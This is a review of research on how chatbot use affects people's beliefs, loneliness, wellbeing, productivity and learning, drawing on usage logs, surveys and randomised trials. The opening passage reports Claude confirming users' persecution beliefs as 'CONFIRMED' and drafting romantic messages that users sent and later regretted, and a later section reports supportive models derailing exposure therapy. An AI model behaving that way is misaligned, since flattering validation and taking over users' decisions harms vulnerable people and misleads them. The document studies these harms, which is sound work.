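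In severe cases of reality distortion, Claude mostly endorsed what users already believed and seldom made things up. Some users thought relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In cases of action distortion, Claude wrote whole messages to users' romantic interests, sometimes with instructions on when to send them, and users came back for the next one. Users usually asked for this kind of help and rarely objected to what they got. These accounts come from the system's group descriptions, so they may be somewhat lurid. The rates are more reliable because they come from fixed categories that include "none".

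### How far to trust the rates

Even so, the severe rates could be quite inaccurate. The team found that more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of the human rating, but by that standard, rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If Opus had rated one in ten of the moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the cases it rated severe. The screening step, by contrast, makes the rates too low, because it removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations.

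The team also measured "authority projection", in which a user treats Claude as a superior, for example by calling it "Master". Many of the flagged conversations were false positives in which users told Claude to address *them* as "Master". Some of these were coding sessions in which Claude reported that it had solved the problem, "my master".

Authority projection was one of four conditions the team thought might make disempowerment more likely. The others were emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, or about 300,000 a day at the volume in the table. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these conditions were more severe. However, the same model rated both, and it may have rated a conversation higher in some respects because it sounded alarming in another.

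Sharma and colleagues found that users' messages suggested they had come to believe what Claude told them (reality distortion) in 0.048% of conversations and had acted on it (action distortion) in 0.018%. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say that they regretted it and "it wasn't me". The team thinks the true rates are probably higher, since many people would never come back to report what happened. That seems right, although some of the detected cases may be misreadings.

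### What users thought of these conversations

Users of Claude.ai can give a reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that had this feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. On all three scales, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

When there were signs that the harm had occurred, users' approval fell below average for value judgements and actions, where they often expressed regret. It stayed above average for reality distortion, presumably because someone who believes a false theory has no reason to complain about the chatbot that confirmed it. A company that judged its product by users' ratings would therefore be likely to miss reality distortion in particular.

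The ratings would matter even more if developers trained models to earn them. To see what training might reward, the team wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the answers scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection barely changed how common disempowering answers were. So the reward model didn't favour such answers, as users seemed to, but it did little to discourage them. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the result is weak evidence of how often such answers occur in normal use.

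The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued gradually over several months, and the team does not attribute it to any one cause. A shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole increase, because the share rose within the riskiest topics too.

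Part of the rise could come from improvements in the model. For example, of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 might have disempowerment potential and 500 might be complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.7% even though their number hasn't changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or a different set of people may have started giving feedback.

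### Whether people change or the users do

A trend in a company's logs can look like a change in users' behaviour when individual users have changed very little. Hicke and Tomlinson tested this with data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed 11,905 users who appear to have started between April and September 2024, and compared them with a daily sample of about 1,000 conversations from new users in the same period.

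In the daily samples, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of Copilot conversations to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. From these figures alone, a reader might conclude that people were learning to use Copilot for harder tasks.

Individual users barely changed. Their sentences became 6–10% longer, a sign of more complex requests, and the share of conversations in which they appeared to complete their task rose by 0–2%. Changes in the daily samples were about three times as large as these individual changes, and differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large. Heavy users had been different from the start, and the overall trends came mostly from people who joined later and brought different habits. Users also settled into routines, and the variety of tasks they attempted fell by roughly 10–30% over time.

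The figure for completed tasks is weak. Two people who judged a sample of conversations agreed only 62% of the time, and GPT-4o mini, the model that classified the conversations, agreed with them even less. It often marked a task as incomplete when the user had only said "Hi". The finding that habits persist is stronger, because it also holds for simpler measures, such as sentence length. But it relies on averages, which might not change if some users came to depend on Copilot and as many others lost interest.

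ChatGPT's records seem to show the opposite. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes among existing users. But they compared cohorts, groups of users who signed up in the same period. A cohort's share of non-work messages can rise even if no individual's share does, for example if people who use ChatGPT for work leave, or if those who use it for personal matters start sending more messages. The studies also cover different products and measure different things, so both could be right. A company would have to follow the same individuals, as Hicke and Tomlinson did, to find out whether people turn to a chatbot for more personal matters over time.

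Disempowerment potential increased on Claude.ai, but Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they cannot tell whether the increase came from existing users becoming more dependent or from already vulnerable people joining.

### What happens outside the conversation

A chatbot's logs would not show whether the asthma patient went to hospital unless the patient came back and mentioned it. Tamkin and colleagues list this among the basic limits of their method, and add that it cannot pick out rare events. The rule that drops small groups protects privacy, but it would also hide a serious harm that affected only a handful of people.

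A company also cannot tell from its logs what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose 2% of people who ask for help with a break-up message later say they regret sending it. The chatbot may have made matters worse, or it may have helped if, say, 5% of people regret the messages they write alone. The company cannot determine which from the logs, because they include nobody who faced the same problem without the chatbot.

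The people who remain in the logs may also have had better experiences than those who left. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot for advice and 100 of them fare badly. If 80 of those 100 quit within a month, along with 100 satisfied users, 820 people remain, of whom 20 fared badly. A study of the remaining users would put the rate of harm at 2.4% instead of 10%. Such a study could also overstate the rate, if the people a chatbot harms become the most attached to it.

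A company also sees only the conversations people have with its own product. Someone who dislikes Claude's answer about their marriage can ask ChatGPT, and neither company will know what the other's chatbot said or which advice the person followed. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking people directly, and a few studies have linked users' survey answers to their usage records.

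## Trials and surveys on wellbeing and relationships

Researchers usually study whether a chatbot leaves people happier or lonelier by asking its users. Some also change how people use AI and compare their answers with those of other people. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published one study of each kind. Both tested ChatGPT before GPT-5 was released, when its voice mode ran on GPT-4o.

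For the observational study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), Phang and colleagues used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of empathy, affection or support, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. (OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gives a total of nearly 40 million "interactions", which may be a count of messages.) The vast majority of conversations contained no such signs. The signs were common only among a small group of the heaviest users of the voice mode, who were also more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

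If emotional use is this concentrated, an average can easily hide its effects. Psychologists often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Typically, about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If a chatbot made 1% of its users lonelier by half a standard deviation, average loneliness across all users would rise by 0.005 standard deviations, far too little for an ordinary trial to detect.

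### Four weeks of ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen), with about 109 people in each. The participants reported their loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use.

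In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes. The joint summary from March 2025, however, linked short use of the voice modes to better wellbeing, and personal conversations to more loneliness but less dependence. Given the revision, these claims deserve little weight.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. This is only a correlation, because the trial randomly assigned people to type or speak to ChatGPT but let them choose how long to use it. Lonely people may have more time for a chatbot and more reason to open it. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start solves only part of this problem. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably use ChatGPT more and also report more loneliness by the fourth, even if the chatbot had no effect.

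The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT. If people who typed and people who spoke ended up equally lonely, ChatGPT might have helped both groups, harmed both or done nothing to either.

Researchers can learn a little more by following people for longer and checking which change comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. The apparent direction of the effect depended on the measure they used. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt.

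### Two weeks without AI

An experiment that takes AI away from people who already use it avoids some of these problems. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. The experiment ran in two waves between 6 May and 7 July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from any device.

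Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for companionship. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the team collected.

The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if giving up AI for longer had no effect.

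| Outcome | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| Loneliness, two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Feeling competent, two weeks after use resumed | +0.18 | 0.004 |

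Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly. The paper's abstract states that people spent significantly more time socialising, but the overall difference between the groups was not significant. It did grow significantly over the two weeks.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI displaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. In 7.7% of the two-week group's written comments, participants described turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others mentioned having more free time or being more present in conversations. In 42% of the comments, participants reported little or no change in their social lives, and in about 9% they described worse or mixed experiences.

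An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, it would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The true effect could be much smaller or nearly twice as large, since the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.19. A small average effect could still matter if it applied to hundreds of millions of people, or if it grew over years of use.

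### How much the participants' answers can bear

The evidence on loneliness comes from self-reported questionnaire answers. Mitchell and colleagues note that psychologists have validated such scales in large populations, so the scores probably track loneliness reasonably well in general. But people may still answer differently because they know which group they are in. A drug trial can use a placebo to keep patients from knowing this, but people know when they have given up ChatGPT, and after two weeks without it they may want to feel that the effort was worthwhile.

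The one-day group was meant to reduce this problem, since everyone gave up AI for at least a while. It is also somewhat reassuring that mood and wellbeing did not clearly improve, because people trying to please the researchers would probably have reported gains there too.

The follow-up gives more reason for caution. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. Yet ChatGPT records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records may have been too noisy to reveal one, or people may have reported the habits they wanted to have. If their use had returned to normal, the lasting fall in loneliness would need another explanation, such as renewed friendships.

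People in the two-week group also earned an $80 bonus if they kept to the ban, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. This may be why 86% of the two-week group completed the final questionnaire but only 74% of the one-day group did. If the extra people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the experiment would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. By a rough calculation, they would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely to explain the whole effect, which seems unlikely, but a difference of less than 0.1 could be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

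The team registered loneliness as a main outcome in advance, so they did not pick it afterwards as the best of many results. But they had planned the sample to detect an effect of at least 0.3, and they later changed the main analysis from comparing the first and last questionnaires to using all five. Comparing only the first and last, with a correction for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction.

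Of those in the two-week group who completed the final questionnaire, 81% complied fully with the ban. The lapses probably made the measured effect smaller than that of complete abstinence. The sample left out the people most attached to AI, because participants had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. Of the 7,900 users the team screened, 2,895 met this and the other criteria.

### Adding conversations instead of removing them

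A trial in France instead asked people to talk to AI more. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice, while the rest carried on as usual. A smaller trial by Li and colleagues, described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), compared a chatbot with a human stranger. The designs differ mainly in what they compared AI use with.

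| Trial | People and duration | AI | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | ChatGPT, before March 2025 | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | AI assistants, May–July 2026 | One day without AI | Lower after two weeks without AI |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 28 days | Any AI tool, early 2026 | Usual habits | Higher with daily personal conversations |
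| Li and colleagues, in UBC News | 296 new university students, two weeks | A chatbot designed as a supportive friend | A human stranger, or a one-sentence diary | Lower only with the human stranger |

The French participants who talked to AI every day also became less satisfied with their lives, felt more depressed and ate more dinners alone. Yet *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they found their AI conversations more pleasant than the control group did, so enjoyment was a poor indicator of loneliness.

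In a trial this large, even a tiny effect could be statistically significant. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), even 8,000 participants would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The outcomes, including meals eaten alone, were again self-reported. Thinking about personal troubles every day might also make people feel lonelier, whether or not they discuss them with AI. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes prolong rumination or reinforce grievances, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call someone.

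The diary group in Li and colleagues' trial helps with this problem because it also did something brief every day. The chatbot was no more effective than the diary at reducing loneliness, but the trial also didn't show the harm that the French trial found. Two weeks with 296 students may have been too little to detect a small effect.

People can also feel better right after a conversation without becoming less lonely over time. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes a caring chatbot that De Freitas and colleagues built on GPT-3, a model from 2020. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, a single 15-minute conversation with an empathetic version reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did. People also felt relief when they talked to it every day for a week. This is compatible with the French result, since a chat could cheer someone up that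 evening and still replace dinner with a friend later in the month.

### A survey of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, is an observational study. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and linked their answers to its usage logs. The results cover whichever Claude models these people used during that time. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the survey measured life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Just under 70% of people said their life was going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

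How much people used Claude was barely related to their wellbeing, whether Anthropic counted minutes, active days or conversations. Wellbeing was more closely related to how deliberately people used AI, which Anthropic scored out of 5 based on whether they used it on purpose and felt in control of the habit. More than a third said they sometimes used AI out of habit when they didn't need it. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅, reports that people with higher scores did better on all four measures. The strongest correlation was with self-knowledge, at 0.36 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Deliberate use therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge (0.36 squared).

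This doesn't show that using AI more deliberately would make anyone happier. Both scores are self-reported, and someone who feels clear-headed will probably report both knowing their own mind and using AI on purpose. People whose lives are going well may also find it easier to control their habits. A researcher could separate these explanations by encouraging a randomly chosen group of users to set a purpose before opening the chatbot.

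Among the 624 people who answered twice, average felt capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only significant change among the four measures. The fall was 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, about three times the average, but it is unclear what this figure measures. 虎嗅 applies it to capability as a whole, whereas 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), on a Chinese news site, applies it to one question about building new skills and knowledge. In interviews, 25% of the youngest group said AI had worn away one of their skills, compared with 7% of those aged 45 or over.

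凤凰网 concludes that AI should not be blamed for the fall, because it was unrelated to how much people used Claude, and those who increased their use felt slightly more capable. These findings don't rule out a harmful effect. People who are gaining confidence at work might use Claude more because they are taking on more, which could hide the harm. Feeling capable is also different from being skilled, since people can lose confidence while getting better at something, or gain it while getting worse.

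But the survey can't show that AI caused the fall either, because it has no comparison group of similar people who didn't use AI. Many young adults start a new course or look for a job around September, and either could make them feel less capable. If scores among young adults who didn't use AI had fallen by 0.25 over the same six months, only 0.02 of the 0.27 fall could be attributed to AI. If their scores had risen by 0.05, the difference between the groups would be 0.32.

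The two averages describe the same 624 people, so the fall isn't merely the result of more confident people leaving. But another 1,568 people took the March survey and not the September one, and their capability may have changed by a different amount. If it had stayed the same, the average fall for everyone would be about 0.03 instead of 0.09. If it had fallen by 0.18, the average fall would be about 0.15.

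The sample was also selective at recruitment. Anthropic recruited active, paying users, so the survey, like the usage logs, leaves out people who had already quit. People with strong feelings about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the finding that heavy use is harmless, so outsiders have good reason to repeat the study.

### Why the survey and the experiment can both be right

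The survey compares people who use Claude a lot with people who use it less, while the experiment compares nearly normal use with almost none. This difference may explain why the amount of AI use appears to hardly matter in the survey, while the experiment suggests that people would be less lonely without AI.

One possible explanation is that the habit of asking AI first slightly reduces each person's contact with others, however long they spend on it. A survey of users would then find no link between minutes of use and loneliness, yet taking AI away would make them all a little less lonely. The experiment's data fit this explanation. The time people normally spent on AI each day did not predict how much their loneliness fell (p = 0.97), but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares people within the trial who chose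 when to join ChatGPT.

The experiment's effect is also so small that it would be hard to detect in a survey. A difference of 0.10 standard deviations between two equally sized groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05, which other differences between light and heavy users could easily cancel out. For example, people with demanding jobs might use Claude more and also see more colleagues.

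The studies also differ in which AI use they cover. Anthropic's logs record only Claude use, so a heavy ChatGPT user who rarely opens Claude would count as a light user. In the experiment, researchers tried to block every common assistant. The findings on general wellbeing are similar, since giving up AI had no significant effect on it and the amount of Claude use was barely related to it.

Relationship scores in the survey did not change significantly over the six months, but 虎嗅 reports that 7% of people turned to AI instead of asking others for help, which is a small sign of displacement. This may be harmless if they still see their friends as often, but Zhao and colleagues think this kind of change makes people lonelier.

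The results on capability are harder to compare. The two-week group felt more competent than the one-day group two weeks after they could use AI again, but not at the end of the ban. This could be because AI reduces people's confidence in their abilities, which would fit one reading of Anthropic's survey, or because people felt proud of having managed two weeks without AI.

### A chatbot built for treatment

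In 2025, Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat people's symptoms, in a randomised trial with 210 people. They found significant reductions in symptoms of depression and anxiety and in the risk of eating disorders. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, call it the most rigorous trial of its kind to date.

Suhas and colleagues report that most research on mental-health chatbots measures user experience instead of clinical outcomes, and that only 16% of chatbots based on large language models have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants in total. On average, chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, but neither effect was substantial three months later.

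The Therabot trial's results may not apply to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, which may respond quite differently to the same patient. In prolonged exposure, for example, a treatment for trauma, patients deliberately return to a painful memory to become less afraid of it. A model trained to be supportive may try to calm the patient, which interrupts the treatment. Suhas and colleagues tested four models on 250 scenarios of this kind. The models were nearly perfect at acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe cases three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. Other language models did the scoring and no patients took part, so the study shows how a general chatbot could fail at therapy but doesn't measure how often one harms anyone.

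People in these studies also used AI for different reasons. Therabot's participants used it to treat their symptoms, while most people in the deactivation experiment used ChatGPT to get things done. Less depression in the first group is therefore little evidence about whether the second group will see their friends less often. For the same reason, Fréget and colleagues' finding of harm when people held personal conversations with AI tools of their choice is not evidence that Therabot makes its patients lonelier.

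## Trials on work, learning and skill

Some of the Claude users Anthropic surveyed felt less capable after six months, but people can misjudge both their own abilities and what AI does for them. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how well people do a task with AI, how much they think it helped, and what they can do later without it. In trials with programmers and students, a good result on one of these measures has often come with a poor result on another.

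### Developers who thought AI made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Together they completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

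Before each task, developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After the trial, they estimated how much time AI had saved them.

| | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
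| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Trial result | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers made forecasts for individual tasks that correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (about 0.6). But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

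Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it, and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Some said using AI took less effort, which may be one reason it felt faster.

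The slowdown may not apply to other developers. The developers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and old, averaging over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues found evidence that both factors contributed to the slowdown, and they think AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39% more time.

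Repeating the trial elsewhere could give a very different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes that results vary between such trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, a new trial could plausibly find anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase in the time taken, even with the same AI.

### When people won't work without AI

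METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with the latest tools. By then, more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now appeared to cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

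These estimates look like a modest improvement, but METR considers them unreliable because a growing number of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI and declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, while AI cuts the other four from ten hours each to two. All ten would take 52 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 62%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will show no saving.

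METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to measure how long the agent's task had taken them.

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates are likely a lower bound. This seems right, since the people and tasks missing from the study are mostly those for which developers expected AI to help most. The size of the speedup is still unknown.

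METR has looked for other methods, including an analysis of its own staff's Claude Code records. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, randomly assigned people to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that gives a model additional training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody has to give up AI, so refusals should be less of a problem. But the trial can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, because no group did that.

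Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median reported gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needs one.

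The survey answers are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents weren't a representative sample.

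A gain for one worker may not become a gain for the employer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Productivity in writing code rose, but the firms' software output didn't rise by as much. After firms adopted agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent more of it back for changes.

### Practice scores and exam scores

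In the developer trials, the goal was to get the work done. At school, students usually solve mathematics problems to learn how to solve others, so a tool that improves their answers can still hinder their learning.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of how generative AI affects high school students' mathematics learning, with nearly 1,000 participants. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions covering roughly 15% of the term's mathematics.

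One group of students practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was designed to protect learning by using guidance from teachers and withholding the answers. All the students later took an exam without AI.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%, compared with the group without AI. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. All of these are relative changes. If the students without AI had averaged 30 marks out of 100 on both tests (an invented figure), the results would look like this:

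| | Practice, with AI if available | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | About 30 |

A school that judged these tools by practice scores would think both were excellent for learning. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", relying on it for the work that would have taught them the method. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but seems to have left students about as able as if they had used a textbook.

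### Programmers learning a new library

In a trial for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior software engineers learned Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half could use a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, and the other half had only documentation and web search. Everyone completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz.

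PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The widely reported "17% lower" is therefore a difference of 17 percentage points, or a relative fall of about a quarter, and isn't comparable with the 17% relative fall in the school trial. Engineer's Codex, a programming newsletter, reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the exact size depends on the calculation. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01).

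The engineers with AI finished in a median of about 19.5 minutes, compared with 23 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. So on average they learned less without clearly saving time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging. This is worrying because people who have AI write their code still need to notice errors in it.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. People who delegated everything saved some time. But the researchers randomly assigned only access to AI, and participants chose how to use it. Those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more interested in Trio or better programmers. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some people an assistant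 that explains but won't write code.

### The Stanford review

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education for studies that could test cause and effect. Their review, from November 2026, covers 52 such papers, up from 20 in March.

Some of the other 1,634 papers also had comparison groups. Of the 868 papers added to the collection since the earlier review, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which compare groups without random assignment. A language model helped to screen these 201, researchers read 97, and 32 met the review's standard. The total is small because selection was strict as well as because trials are scarce. Most of the new studies took place in universities, although the review is meant to inform schools.

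The review finds that AI is more likely to help students learn when it explains material, guides practice or gives feedback than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. In one of the trials, by Barcaui, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI prepared a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. Under supervision, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI knew more about the topic immediately and a week later. Students who used AI mainly to draft the essay wrote better ones at the time, but lost this advantage when they later wrote without it. As in the programmer trial, students chose how to use the AI, so this last comparison is only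 suggestive.

Students' opinions of a tool were a poor guide to how much they learned from it. Four trials in the review, by Gardella, Henze, Cao and Heldreth and their colleagues, show how the two can differ or agree.

| Trial | What researchers compared | How it felt | Test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardella, 22 programmers | GitHub Copilot, or a human partner | Less work with Copilot | No benefit from Copilot when working alone a week later |
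| Henze, 50 student teachers | A GPT-4o chatbot, or Excel | The chatbot was more enjoyable and seemed more effective | No significant difference |
| Cao, 199 college students | GPT-5 giving answers and explanations at once, or hints first | Hints were more encouraging and made students feel more independent | Higher scores with immediate answers |
| Heldreth, 58 high-school students | An interactive AI textbook, or a static digital one | The AI textbook was a better experience | Higher scores with AI, including 3–7 days later |

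The trial by Cao and colleagues casts doubt on the conclusion, drawn from the Turkish school trial, that chatbots should withhold answers. Its students seem to have received the answers as feedback on work they had submitted, whereas users of GPT Base could ask for a solution before trying the problem. If this explains the different results, a chatbot could safely give the answer once the student has made a serious attempt. But the trials also differed in subject, age group and model, and another study in the review found no significant benefit from making students try first.

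AI can also affect people other than its user. A study in England by Roy and colleagues found that AI reduced teachers' preparation time without any detected loss in the quality of their lesson plans. But when Sungu and colleagues gave secondary teachers in Turkey an AI tool, the students became less motivated, even though nobody had told them that their teachers were using it. Test scores also fell among students of the weaker teachers. A trial that measured only the teachers' time would not have detected either effect.

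### Why lasting ability is hard to measure

Psychologists have long distinguished performance, what someone can do during practice, from learning, what they can still do later. Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term "temporal collapse" for mistaking AI-assisted or short-term performance for lasting ability. They cite research that found people remember things better when they have to work to recall them. A chatbot that removes this effort could therefore improve practice scores while weakening learning.

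Performance is easy to measure because software can record whether the code runs or the answer is correct as soon as the person finishes. To measure lasting ability, researchers have to bring people back weeks or months later, supervise them so that they can't use AI, and hope few have dropped out. They also need a comparison group that has gone without AI in the meantime. Few students would avoid ChatGPT for a whole term because a researcher asked them to, and METR has found that even paid developers resist working without AI for part of their time. METR also notes that trials may get more expensive as AI improves, because tasks done without it will take longer by comparison.

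Much of the evidence on "lasting" ability comes from tests taken soon after people stop using AI. Anthropic notes that the engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study took their quiz only minutes after using the concepts it covered. In the Stanford review, some gains lasted from three days to a week, but no study established whether they last longer. Early losses could also fade, for example if the engineers used Trio, the Python library in the study, every day for the next month.

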